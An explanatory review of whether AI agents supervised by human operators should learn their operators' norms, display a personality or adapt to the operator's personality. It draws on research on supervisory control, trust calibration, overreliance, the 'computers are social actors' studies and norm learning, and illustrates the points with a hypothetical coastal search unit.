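# Should AI agents under human supervision model their operators' norms and personality?

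## What does it mean for a supervised agent to model norms and personality?

A supervised system is an agent or other automation that acts on its own while a person, the operator, monitors it, directs it and can overrule it. Autopilots, military drones and AI assistants that edit documents or write code can all work this way. Since about 2000, researchers have proposed that such systems should learn how their operators want to be treated, for instance when to interrupt them. Some have also proposed that the systems should have a personality of their own or take account of the operator's.

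Suppose one operator is responsible for six aircraft searching a stretch of coast. She flies one by remote control, and software agents fly the other five. One agent finishes its search early, with fuel to spare, while the operator's own aircraft falls behind schedule. The agent could offer to help, take over part of her search area without asking, or do nothing. An offer would take a few seconds of her attention, perhaps while she is lining up a camera on a moving boat, but doing nothing could leave part of the coast unsearched. The right choice depends on what operators in her unit expect of a wingman, her own preferences, and what she is doing at that moment. In 2003, researchers put agents in a similar position using simulated combat aircraft.

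### Supervisory control

When a person supervises a machine, engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of the operator's role. The operator plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. An agent that offers help interrupts this cycle. According to research the review cites, interruptions are most disruptive while people are forming a plan or judging a result. In one simulation, instant messages distracted people who were supervising Tomahawk missiles and left them with a poorer grasp of the situation when they returned to the missiles.

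How much the agent may do without permission is a separate design choice. Under *management by consent*, it must ask before it acts. Under *management by exception*, it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Preferences between the two can vary with the situation, even within one profession. In a survey that Chen and colleagues describe, airline pilots mostly preferred consent in normal conditions, but preferred exception under time pressure or heavy workload, and for tasks that were very complex or not very critical.

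People also deal with autonomous systems in roles other than supervisor. The preface to *Human Interaction with Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, from a 2003 symposium held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), distinguishes four human roles: supervisor, bystander, collaborator, and user of assistive agents. A mechanic who walks by while a drone is taxiing is a bystander; the drone could hurt her, but she gives it no orders. A pilot who splits a search area with an agent is its collaborator. An officer whose software sorts incoming messages is using an assistive agent.

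One person can hold several of these roles within a minute. The operator on the coast supervises five agents, but she also becomes a collaborator of any agent that joins her own search. The change matters because people expect different manners from a subordinate than from a partner. The organisers listed several problems, including automation that intrudes or distracts because it ignores people's priorities and preferences.

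### Norms, preferences, etiquette and personality

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that each other follow. This demand separates norms from preferences. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference because nobody insists that others do it, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. For supervised systems, an *interaction norm* is a shared expectation about how the agent should deal with people, such as "Stay off the radio while another crew reports an emergency". The coast operator's wish to see fuel figures in minutes instead of litres is a preference.

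Norms vary in strength and hold only in particular settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which actions were called for in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to the scene. The formal notation they discuss gives each action *A* in each context *C* a value 𝔻(*A*, *C*) from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (required), with 0.5 for optional. A confidence interval around the value represents how widely the community follows the norm. For the coast agent, 𝔻(offer help, operator in level flight) might be 0.8, and 𝔻(offer help, operator aiming the camera) might be 0.1.

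An agent that learns from one operator will have trouble telling her norms from her preferences. If she turns down help three times while aiming, she may be following her unit's custom or she may just prefer to work alone. The difference shows when another operator takes over, because the unit's norms still apply but her preferences don't.

*Automation etiquette*, a narrower concept than either, is the degree to which a system's timing and manner of communicating fit what people expect of a good colleague. It has little to do with polite wording. If an operator is already steering an aircraft to the tanker, an agent that reports the aircraft's low fuel has poor etiquette, even if the report is accurate. So does an agent that loses its position signal and doesn't warn the operator, because operators tend to assume that silence means all is well.

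Personality is a person's lasting pattern of behaviour across many situations. Psychologists usually describe it with the Big Five, five traits that each run on a continuous scale. An operator high in *openness* tries the unfamiliar route that the planning software proposes. One high in *conscientiousness* works through the whole launch checklist even though the last ten launches went well. One high in *extraversion* chats with the crew through a quiet watch, and one high in *agreeableness* lets a colleague's plan stand to avoid a quarrel. An operator high in *neuroticism*, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions, keeps worrying about an alarm after clearing it.

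In a supervised system, personality can refer to the agent or to its operator. A *displayed personality* is a consistent style of behaviour that people read as the agent's character. A *user personality model* is the agent's estimate of the operator's traits. The estimate is useful only if traits predict how somebody will work with a machine, and the relationship can be the opposite of what people expect. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of why people rely on machines, describes an experiment that used a questionnaire about complacency towards automation, a narrower trait than any of the Big Five. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, while the less complacent caught 18.7%. An agent that used these scores to decide whom to remind about checking would have reminded the people who were already catching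 more failures.

### Three separate proposals

The literature often conflates three kinds of agent: one that learns the operator's norms, one that displays a personality, and one that adapts to the operator's personality. The evidence for each is different, and a designer can easily build any one without the others.

Three versions of the coast agent illustrate the differences. The first records which offers the operator accepted and when, and it stops sending offers while she is aiming. Its messages are bare text, the same for every user, and it doesn't model her personality. It has learned only something about her norms, mixed with her preferences. The second is breezy and encouraging, and congratulates her on each find. It offers help whenever her aircraft is ten minutes late, whoever is flying and whatever she is doing. It displays a personality but has learned no norms. The third takes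 her conscientiousness score from a questionnaire and, because the score is high, sends her the full status checklist instead of the summary other operators get. The checklist has the same flat wording for everyone who gets it, and it arrives even during a radio call, which is terrible etiquette. This agent adapts to her personality but displays none of its own.

Real proposals usually don't separate modeling the operator from displaying a personality so cleanly. *Agents with Personality* (Woodley et al., 2007) concerns display, and proposes giving personality traits both to each unmanned aircraft and to the interface through which one operator would control several of them. Matching combines modeling and display, since the agent estimates the operator's traits and then picks a personality to display that suits them. Research that Lee and See review suggests that dominant users like software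 that tells them they should definitely do something, while submissive users like advice that begins with "perhaps."

Experiments can also test a combination of traits without having the agent adapt. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people each make advertisements with an AI agent. They measured each person's Big Five traits with a ten-question survey and used written instructions to set each agent high or low on each trait at random. The agents saw the chat and the shared workspace but not the survey scores. Because the pairings were random, the experiment provides evidence about *personality pairing*, the combination of a person's traits with an agent's displayed personality. It doesn't show whether an agent could infer a person's traits and choose well for itself.

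### What the studies measure

Researchers have judged these agents by several outcomes. The simplest is task performance, such as targets found, faults diagnosed or advertisements clicked. Researchers often measure workload by asking operators how hard the task was, and they usually measure trust and liking with questionnaires too. They measure reliance by behaviour, such as how often the operator accepts the agent's recommendation or leaves it to run. Error detection is the share of the agent's mistakes that the operator catches. It deserves special weight for a supervised system, because catching mistakes is a large part of the supervisor's job.

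These outcomes often diverge. In one study of unmanned aircraft that Chen and colleagues review, operators with complex tasks tended to prefer management by exception, which lowered their sense of workload but also their performance, because they settled for adequate decisions. In another study, an automated aid helped people diagnose faults and left them more capacity for a second task, but about half of them followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis, which an average score would have hidden. Ju and Aral found that personality pairing changed the quality of the advertisements, but no single pairing had a statistically reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork.

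Liking and trust are even less closely tied to performance than workload is. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. On their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow, so an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, participants knew that a target detector was better than they were, but 84% of them still underused it.

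Suppose a friendlier manner raises the operator's trust and she relies on the agent more, although its recommendations are no more accurate than before. She is better off if she had been ignoring good advice, but worse off if she had been checking the agent's recommendations about as much as they deserved.

### Calibrated trust and overreliance

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little trust distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

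Overtrust tends to produce *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's output when the person should have checked or rejected it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They add that overreliance is harder to identify with language models than with older automation, because an answer can be partly right and questions about personal life may have no agreed right answer.

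Suppose the coast agent labels 100 objects as "boat" or "not a boat" and gets 80 right. The operator can accept or reverse each label. Because there are only two labels, reversing a wrong one always gives the right answer. The figures here and below are invented.

| Operator's behaviour | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
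| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Distrusts the agent | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Accepts 80 labels at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Checks well | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Checks less after the agent becomes friendlier | 79 | 14 | 85 |

Between the last two rows, the operator's acceptances rise from 80 to 93. She would probably report more trust and might well enjoy the work more. She also makes seven more mistakes, because she now accepts 14 of the agent's 20 errors instead of 4.

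The operator who accepts 80 labels at random matches her rate of acceptance exactly to the agent's reliability, yet she does worse than someone who accepts everything. The right overall level of trust is of little use unless the operator can also tell *which* outputs to doubt. Lee and See use the term specificity for trust that follows the system's particular functions and its changes from moment to moment. If the operator cannot tell good labels from bad, and would get fewer than 80 right on her own, accepting everything is her best policy, and the fault lies in a design that gives her nothing to check the labels against.

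A trust rating is weak evidence of good supervision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Even the accuracy of final decisions cannot distinguish a person who spotted an error from one who happened to agree with a correct machine. Newer studies therefore record each person's answer before and after showing the advice. They then measure how often people who started wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

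Twenty of the 22 experiments used a procedure with at least these two steps. In experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, people who committed to an answer before seeing the machine's tended to stick with their own, even when it was worse. People who saw the machine's answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much. An operator at a console usually gets the scene and the agent's label at the same time, so the common laboratory procedure may well understate how much she would over-rely on the label.

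## Why would an operator want an agent with social skills?

An operator supervising six aircraft needs to know roughly what the agents will do in the next ten minutes, and she needs to be able to stop them. The practical arguments for social skills start from these needs, not from a wish for pleasant company. Since the 1990s, advocates have also relied on a claim from psychology that people treat computers much as they treat each other, but recent experiments have cast doubt on it.

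### Predictability, fit and control

A 1999 paper at AAAI's symposium *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, on systems whose freedom to act people can widen or narrow, objected that discussions of autonomy largely ignored norms. It argued that an agent with norms can form accurate and consistent models of the agents around it and so predict their behaviour better, which makes it more autonomous.

Suppose every aircraft in the coast unit stays out of its neighbour's search area unless the neighbour invites it in. When the agent plans its next leg, it can assume that the operator's aircraft will stay in its own area, and the operator can assume the same of the agent. Neither has to work out how the other plans. A rule that restricts the agent can therefore give it more freedom, because the operator can leave it alone for longer.

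This argument supports agents that follow norms. It gives no reason for them to display a personality, and it supports modelling the operator's personality only if her traits predict her actions better than her unit's rules do. It doesn't quite justify *learning* norms either, because a designer could program the rule about search areas. Learning can also make an agent harder to predict. If an agent concludes after three refusals that the operator doesn't want help while aiming, it will stop offering without telling her, and she may still be counting on the offer.

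In 2003 Jeffrey Bradshaw, a computer scientist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and his colleagues asked what would make people accept agents for serious work. They argued that people want technical assurance that an agent will stay within limits that other software enforces. They also argued that agents should fit socially into the way people actually work together, which designers should learn by watching them work. They proposed meeting both needs with explicit written policies that people could keep adjusting.

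A policy in this sense is a rule that sits outside the agent's own program. In KAoS, the group's software for managing such rules, an authorisation policy permits or forbids an action, and an obligation policy requires an action or waives the requirement. After a week of watching the coast unit, a designer might write these:

- An agent may not enter the operator's search area without her approval.
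- An agent that loses its position signal must warn her within five seconds.
- During an emergency radio call, agents must hold every message that doesn't concern a risk of collision.

Because separate software enforces the policies, they bind an agent even when its planner is badly written. The operator can read them before a flight, and her commander can change one without retraining anything. But someone has to foresee each situation. A policy such as "Hold messages while she is busy" has no effect until someone specifies how a computer can tell that she is busy. Bradshaw's approach supports the proposal to model operators' norms, though with little learning, and it doesn't require modelling their personality.

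Norman (1997), a cognitive scientist who writes about design, expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, he treated the feeling of control as the most important issue. He wanted people to be able to find out what an agent had done for them, trace the steps and undo any they objected to. Agents would need explicit permission for expensive actions. They would report a great deal at first, and users could cut the reports down as their trust grew. The full record should still stay available, much as people like to look over a bank statement although they seldom find a mistake.

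That is a reason to respect one person's preferences about feedback, and a settings menu could handle much of that. There is also a risk that people feel in control when they aren't, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* presumably did while their ship was drifting off course. Norman asked for both a technical guarantee that the system is under control and reassurance for the person using it.

Norman was much warier of making agents seem human. When software recognises spoken words, people tend to assume that it understands language, and a friendly face or name encourages similar assumptions. He saw nothing immoral in human-like agents as long as they deceived nobody, but he advised designers to give people who didn't want one an alternative.

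A recent experiment supports the worry about expectations. Fan and co-authors (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion videos believed more strongly than the other participants that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory, and a second study with 604 people found the same result. An operator who believes an agent has intentions may expect it to notice things it wasn't built to notice.

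### Are computers social actors?

All of this would hold for an operator who thinks of her agents as machinery, but there is also a psychological argument that she can't entirely think of them that way. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that computers warrant it. They called this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass (1996) extended it to pictures and other media in their book *The Media Equation*. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades of computing are too short a time to change them. They held that the effect applied to everyone, whatever their age or experience.

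If they were right, all three kinds of agent are easier to justify. Operators would hold an agent to human norms whether or not its designer had considered them, and would infer a personality from its messages. How well that personality matched their own might also matter, as Nass's studies of dominant and submissive computers set out to show.

People tend to give kinder feedback to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), the standard demonstration, tested whether they are also kinder to a computer that asks about itself. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told everyone that they had answered the same 8 questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly",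 using the computer that had taught them, an identical computer elsewhere, or paper. In the text version, the computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I".

Nass and his co-authors ran one study of 30 people with text-based computers and another of 30 with computers that spoke. In both, people rated the tutoring computer higher when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one. In the text study, their ratings also varied less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of white lies. In the version first published in 1994, the average ratings were 5.6 on the tutoring computer and 4.5 on the other one. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for social psychology, and ten people per group is weak evidence for an effect that large.

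*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 people at a Dutch university, using the original scripts. This time the average rating was 5.7 on both computers, and the ratings were no more uniform on the tutoring computer than on the other. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect, but would probably not miss one as large as the original.

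Alternatively, Heyselaar suggests, people may now assume that all computers share data over the internet, in which case participants may have been polite on both machines. The scores are consistent with this, since both are very close to the 5.6 that the original participants gave when they were supposedly being polite, but comparing ratings across thirty years and two countries is unreliable. The one condition Heyselaar left out, the paper questionnaire, might have helped settle the question.

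Other results also count against a universal effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch's related test with robots in 2020 did not support the prediction of Nass and colleagues. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect among people aged 18 to 29, but found that it persisted among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, who were young when Nass ran the original study.

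Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off as people become familiar with it. In one study that Heyselaar cites, people talked with a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its likability and of the intimacy between them fell with each conversation. An operator may spend years with the same system. Language models may still be new enough that people treat them socially, but *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* assumes this without testing it.

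Nobody seems to have repeated the politeness experiment with a modern chatbot, but related experiments suggest that the way a machine communicates still affects people. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, 284 students judged feedback from either a chatbot or a teacher, in either polite or direct wording. They rated the polite source as more benevolent than the direct one, and the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 study, found that a conversational, human-sounding style still gave a chatbot more social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than before.

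People also respond differently depending on whether they believe they are talking to a human or a machine. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled as human. Studies from long before language models also found that this belief matters. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, people held a text conversation with a program, and those who thought it was a person did much more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. *One size fits all?* adapted a task that measures how considerate people are and found that participants still did not treat robots as they treat humans.

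People tend to be blunt with AI, and they become less polite as an interaction goes on. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) studied politeness in a controlled experiment with 1,684 people. According to the summary in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), politeness towards AI declined over the course of the interaction, and did so faster than politeness between humans. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from spring 2026. The classifier labelled users blunt in 81.5% of them and polite in 5.6%.

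People do seem to notice a machine's manner and judge the machine by it, but how much they do so depends on their age and on what they think they are dealing with. The stronger claim, that everybody automatically treats computers as people, looks false. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still takes social responses as the baseline for research on chatbots, but notes that the original experiments typically used single encounters with computers that followed fixed rules.

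The case for learning norms hardly depends even on the weaker claim. A badly timed message distracts the operator whether she thinks of the agent as a colleague or a machine, and someone who is curt with a machine can still object when it interrupts her. Researchers can also test directly whether an agent's good manners improve its operator's work, as Parasuraman and Miller did with an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. The case for displaying a personality depends much more on people responding socially to computers, because a personality offers little to an operator who sees only a machine. The case for adapting to the operator's own traits needs separate evidence, because people could respond socially to computers even if their Big Five scores revealed nothing about how they want an agent to behave.

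### The case for tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the simulated colleague altogether. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who was building software agents that learned their users' habits. Shneiderman defended interfaces that show people the objects they are working on and let them act on those objects directly, in small, reversible steps. Users can predict what such a system will do and know that the result is their own work. He thought they could lose both with an agent that guesses at their intentions.

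In his later writing on what he calls human-centred AI, Shneiderman rates human control and automation on two separate scales. Engineers often use a single scale that runs from full human control to full automation, so any gain in automation looks like a loss of control. A digital camera is high on both of Shneiderman's scales because it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment. A surgical robot steadies and scales down the movements of the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon doesn't need it to have opinions or charm.

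Shneiderman also thinks a team-mate is a bad model for a computer. Computers have sensors, memory and stamina that no human colleague has, and a designer who imitates a colleague may neglect those advantages. Team-mates share responsibility, which a machine can't do, so calling a machine a team-mate makes it less clear who is responsible for an accident.

His argument has more force against norm learning than it first appears, because a good display could remove the social problem that the agent was supposed to solve. On the kind of console he prefers, the coast operator would see all six search areas on one map, with each agent's planned track and remaining fuel. When an agent finished early, its symbol would turn green. She would notice this when she next looked up and drag the aircraft to wherever she wanted it. Nothing would interrupt her, and the agent would not need to guess whether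 she was willing to accept help.

How people use AI now gives this view some support. Shao and colleagues found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and they describe people as usually using the AI as a tool. The AI worked mostly or entirely on its own in 18.2% of conversations, but that share rose to 58.7% when people wanted presentation slides, where mistakes are easy to catch. However, a human can lead without the AI being just a tool, as a squadron leader leads her pilots. The sample also leaves out Anthropic's agent products, which resemble supervised systems far more than a chat window does.

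Friendliness may not give an agent much influence either. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes research suggesting that people like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. Being more likely to obey an agent helps an operator only when the agent's advice is right.

Maes answered Shneiderman that people have more to do than they can handle directly, so they have to delegate some of it. On the coast console, for example, a green symbol can wait until the operator looks up, but a fuel leak can't, so somebody has to decide which events may interrupt her and when. Any such decision sets an interaction norm, even if the programmer who makes it doesn't think of it that way. An agent that communicates in sentences also inevitably has a manner. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems trained mainly on English text tend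 to default to the direct manners of English speakers, which operators elsewhere may not share.

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Nass made a different case against treating robots as team-mates. They drew on research into human teams and argued that robots lack human-like mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as members of the team. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots. This is consistent with Nass's earlier position, because if people bring human expectations to a machine, they will be more disappointed when it can't meet them.

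The part about mental models is now dated. Members of a good team share a picture of the task and of what each of them knows, so a wingman who hears that her partner is low on fuel expects him to head for the tanker. Robots in 2007 could do little of this, but current language models can infer much about what a person knows and wants from a short exchange. The part about the self is less dated, because an agent has no career or life to lose if the search fails, so an operator may reasonably trust it differently.

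### Team players without a personality

Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich had already proposed a middle course in 2004, keeping the word "team" but asking much less of a machine than of a human team-mate. They asked what a machine must do to take part in joint activity, meaning work in which several parties coordinate to produce something. In their account, the parties make a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to give notice when they can't. The parties must also be able to predict one another, redirect one another as priorities change, and maintain common ground, the knowledge that each can assume the others share.

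For the coast agent, these duties are mundane. It announces a turn before making it and breaks off its search at once when the operator orders it to the tanker. If it is going to run short of fuel, it warns her while there is still time to send another aircraft. The ten challenges that Klein and colleagues drew up for designers, none of which requires a personality, also include reading a partner's signals, helping to manage her attention and limiting the effort of coordination. A human colleague glances across the room to see whether someone is busy before speaking, and an agent needs some equivalent.

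They also saw a problem with adaptation. An agent that keeps adjusting to its operator's way of working becomes harder for her to predict, and she may hesitate to adjust her own habits to it in case their changes conflict. The agent could announce each change, for instance that it will stop offering help while she is aiming, and let her refuse. This gives her one more message to handle, but it is better to take a few seconds for that during a quiet part of the flight than to have the agent surprise her when she is busy.

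The team-player view therefore supports learning norms, provided the operator can see what the agent has learned. On this view, the agent should also model the operator, but mainly what she is doing and intends to do in the next few minutes. A conscientiousness score adds little to that. A displayed personality might help slightly if its consistency made messages easier to read, for example if the agent were terse only in emergencies, but a fixed message format would have the same benefit.

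Klein and colleagues largely agree with Shneiderman about control and predictability, but they differ over how much initiative a machine should take. Shneiderman's console works well when the operator has six aircraft and a calm sea, because she can look at the map when she likes and give each agent its next job. If she had sixty aircraft, or if one agent found a capsized boat while she was guiding another onto a runway, she would need agents that interrupt her when it matters and otherwise leave her alone.

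## How can an agent find out which norms its operator wants?

An agent can learn a good deal about its operator's norms by trying something and seeing how the operator reacts. Agents in the 2003 combat-aircraft system learned this way. They flew some of the simulated aircraft, while a person flew another by remote control. The agents offered the pilot help and asked for help in return, and they learned norms for dealing with the pilot from the simple feedback they got in both cases.

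An agent should record its operator's preferences about offers and requests separately. The operator can decline an offer in a second or two, but she has to put her own work aside to deal with a request. An operator who welcomes every offer may still expect agents to solve their own problems.

### When is an offer worth making?

Suppose the coast agent keeps a running estimate of the chance that its operator wants help. The numbers here are an illustration and not the algorithm of the 2003 system. Before the first offer, the agent treats every possible rate of acceptance, from never to always, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it leads to a simple formula:

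estimate = (acceptances + 1) / (offers + 2)

Three acceptances and one refusal give an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67. Whether that is high enough for another offer depends on the stakes. Suppose an offer scores 2 points if she wants help and −3 if she doesn't, while silence scores 0 either way. If she wants help with probability *p*, an offer scores 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6, so at 0.67 the agent makes another offer. If she refuses it, the estimate falls to 4/7, or 0.57, and the agent stops offering.

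Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out this way of thinking in 1999, in a list of principles for *mixed-initiative* interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the lead. He wanted software to weigh the benefit of acting against the harm of a wrong guess, given the uncertainty about what the person wanted. He also wanted it to time its actions well and behave in a socially appropriate way. His demonstration program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It went ahead when the chance was high, did nothing when it was low, and asked in between.

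The simple rule for the coast agent lacks that middle option. The estimate starts at 0.5, below the threshold, so the agent would never make its first offer unless somebody told it to experiment. If it later stops offering when the estimate is 0.57, it gets no more answers and the estimate stays there. Even an operator who wants help 70% of the time has a 47% chance of refusing at least two of the agent's first five offers, which is enough to stop the agent from ever offering again.

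A less disruptive kind of offer solves both problems. Suppose the agent can also show a small icon on the console. The icon gains only 1.5 points if she wants help, because she may notice it late, and loses 0.5 if she doesn't. It is better than silence whenever *p* is above 0.25, and a spoken offer is better than the icon only when *p* is above 0.83. The agent can start with icons on the first day and keep using them after a few refusals, so it keeps learning.

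The agent should also consider what she was doing when she refused. If both refusals came while she was aiming the camera and all three acceptances came in level flight, the agent should keep separate estimates of 4/5 = 0.80 for level flight and 1/4 = 0.25 for aiming, because the pooled estimate of 0.57 describes neither situation. But every extra distinction leaves fewer answers for each situation. An agent that tracked twenty situations would have to question its operator for weeks before it knew much about any of them, which is a good reason to give it some norms at the start.

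### Writing norms in advance

A designer who writes the norms in advance has to decide whether the agent may revise them. Lacey and Hexmoor, in *Norm Adaptation and Revision in a Multi-Agent System*, argued that it should be allowed to, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a complex environment. They simulated 50 delivery agents in a small city with four junctions. Each agent could obey or ignore the traffic signals. An agent that ran a red light and hit another had to stop for 25 time steps, and the junction closed for just as long.

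| Rule for the agents | Journeys completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys the signals | 360 | 0 |
| Everyone ignores the signals | 372 | 100 |
| Agents with below-average results ignore them | 391 | 38 |
| Agents with above-average results ignore them | 390 | 26 |

Agents that could switch completed about 9% more journeys than agents that always obeyed, but they also had dozens of collisions. An operator responsible for real aircraft would be unlikely to consider that an improvement. Lacey and Hexmoor accepted that safety-critical systems may need fixed norms so that people can predict exactly what an agent will do.

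The experiment also has little to do with what people want. The designers wrote both norms, and each agent chose between them by comparing its own deliveries with the average. No person told the agents which norm to prefer, and the agents could not ask. Revising norms to improve a score is a different task from finding out what an operator expects, and can easily interfere with it.

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) proposed combining written norms with learning. Designers would build a "starting norm base" by asking members of the community which norms apply in each setting and by consulting manuals and training materials. People from the same community would then play a game in which the software proposed what to do in a described situation and they corrected it. The correction would depend on whether the software had misjudged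 the situation, missed a norm, or given a norm the wrong weight. The game would take place in text or virtual reality, so mistakes would hurt nobody. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the proposal when they published it.

Researchers have tested how to ask people about norms. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a beach, and gave them a minute to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. People listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and agreed less on the prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people were also slower to recognise prohibitions than prescriptions.

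That is awkward for an agent whose main social problem is knowing when to keep quiet. A designer who asks operators what a good wingman does will probably get a decent list. To learn what a wingman must never do, the designer may do better to ask about specific cases, such as a call during a landing.

### Learning from corrections

A correction can give an agent more information than a yes or a no. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a robot that clears objects from a table and learns from people who stop it. If someone says "No Baxter, that's mine!" as the robot reaches for a block, the program extracts three things: the block belongs to the speaker, the robot may not throw it away, and this is forbidden because the speaker owns it. The third is a norm that the robot can apply to other objects.

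Often a person corrects the program without giving a reason, and the program has to infer the rule behind the correction. It starts with the broadest possible rule, such as "never throw anything away", and adds conditions until the rule no longer forbids things that people have allowed but still covers the correction. If someone later permits an action that a rule forbids, the program adds an exception. When a person states a rule, the program may narrow it but never widens it. "Don't touch my stuff" might mean "don't touch it while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anyone's stuff".

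For the coast agent, the operator's "not now" would at first suggest the rule "never offer help". But she accepted offers in level flight, so the program would change the rule to something like "never offer help while she is aiming". She can read this rule, unlike an estimate of 0.25, and correct it in a sentence if it is wrong.

The robot can also reason backwards from a rule to the facts. Suppose the coast agent has the rule about aiming but is 40% sure that she is aiming now. There is also a 20% chance that she is on an emergency call, which would independently forbid an offer. The chance that at least one rule forbids the offer is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. If she says that offers are forbidden, the chance that she is aiming rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.40/0.52, or 77%.

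But a surprising correction might instead mean that the rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues used a rough test. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflicted with the current rules, the program looked for new ones. Otherwise it kept the rules and revised its estimate of who owned what.

In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the robot had to learn the norms while doing a job. When told to collect everything it was allowed to, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 8.75 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When told to throw everything away, it made 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15. The robot learned quickly from 20 objects, but a quarter to a third of its decisions were wrong while it learned.

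The simulated teacher was also better than most real ones, because it corrected every mistake. When the teacher didn't correct a guess, the program stored it as a confirmed example. A busy operator who misses a mistake, or can't be bothered to object, would therefore teach the agent that the mistake was fine, so overreliance would do lasting damage.

### Learning by watching

An agent can learn norms without bothering anyone by observing how people treat each other. Suppose the coast agent listens to the radio and initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the unit has a norm against calling a pilot who is aiming. A pilot with something minor to report will wait 90% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each wait multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five waits raise the probability from 10% to 68%. One call after that multiplies the odds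 by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the probability to 30%.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) did this for 68 possible norms at once. In their simulated world, agents gathered apples, kept a river clean and paid each other for the work. A newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It assumed that everyone pursued their own interests but shared the same norms, so when an agent passed up an easy apple, the newcomer could attribute this to a norm. Like the agent in the worked example, it complied with a norm once the probability that the norm existed passed a threshold.

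The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. It found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. Watching for longer didn't raise that share, which had been 47% after the first quarter of the time.

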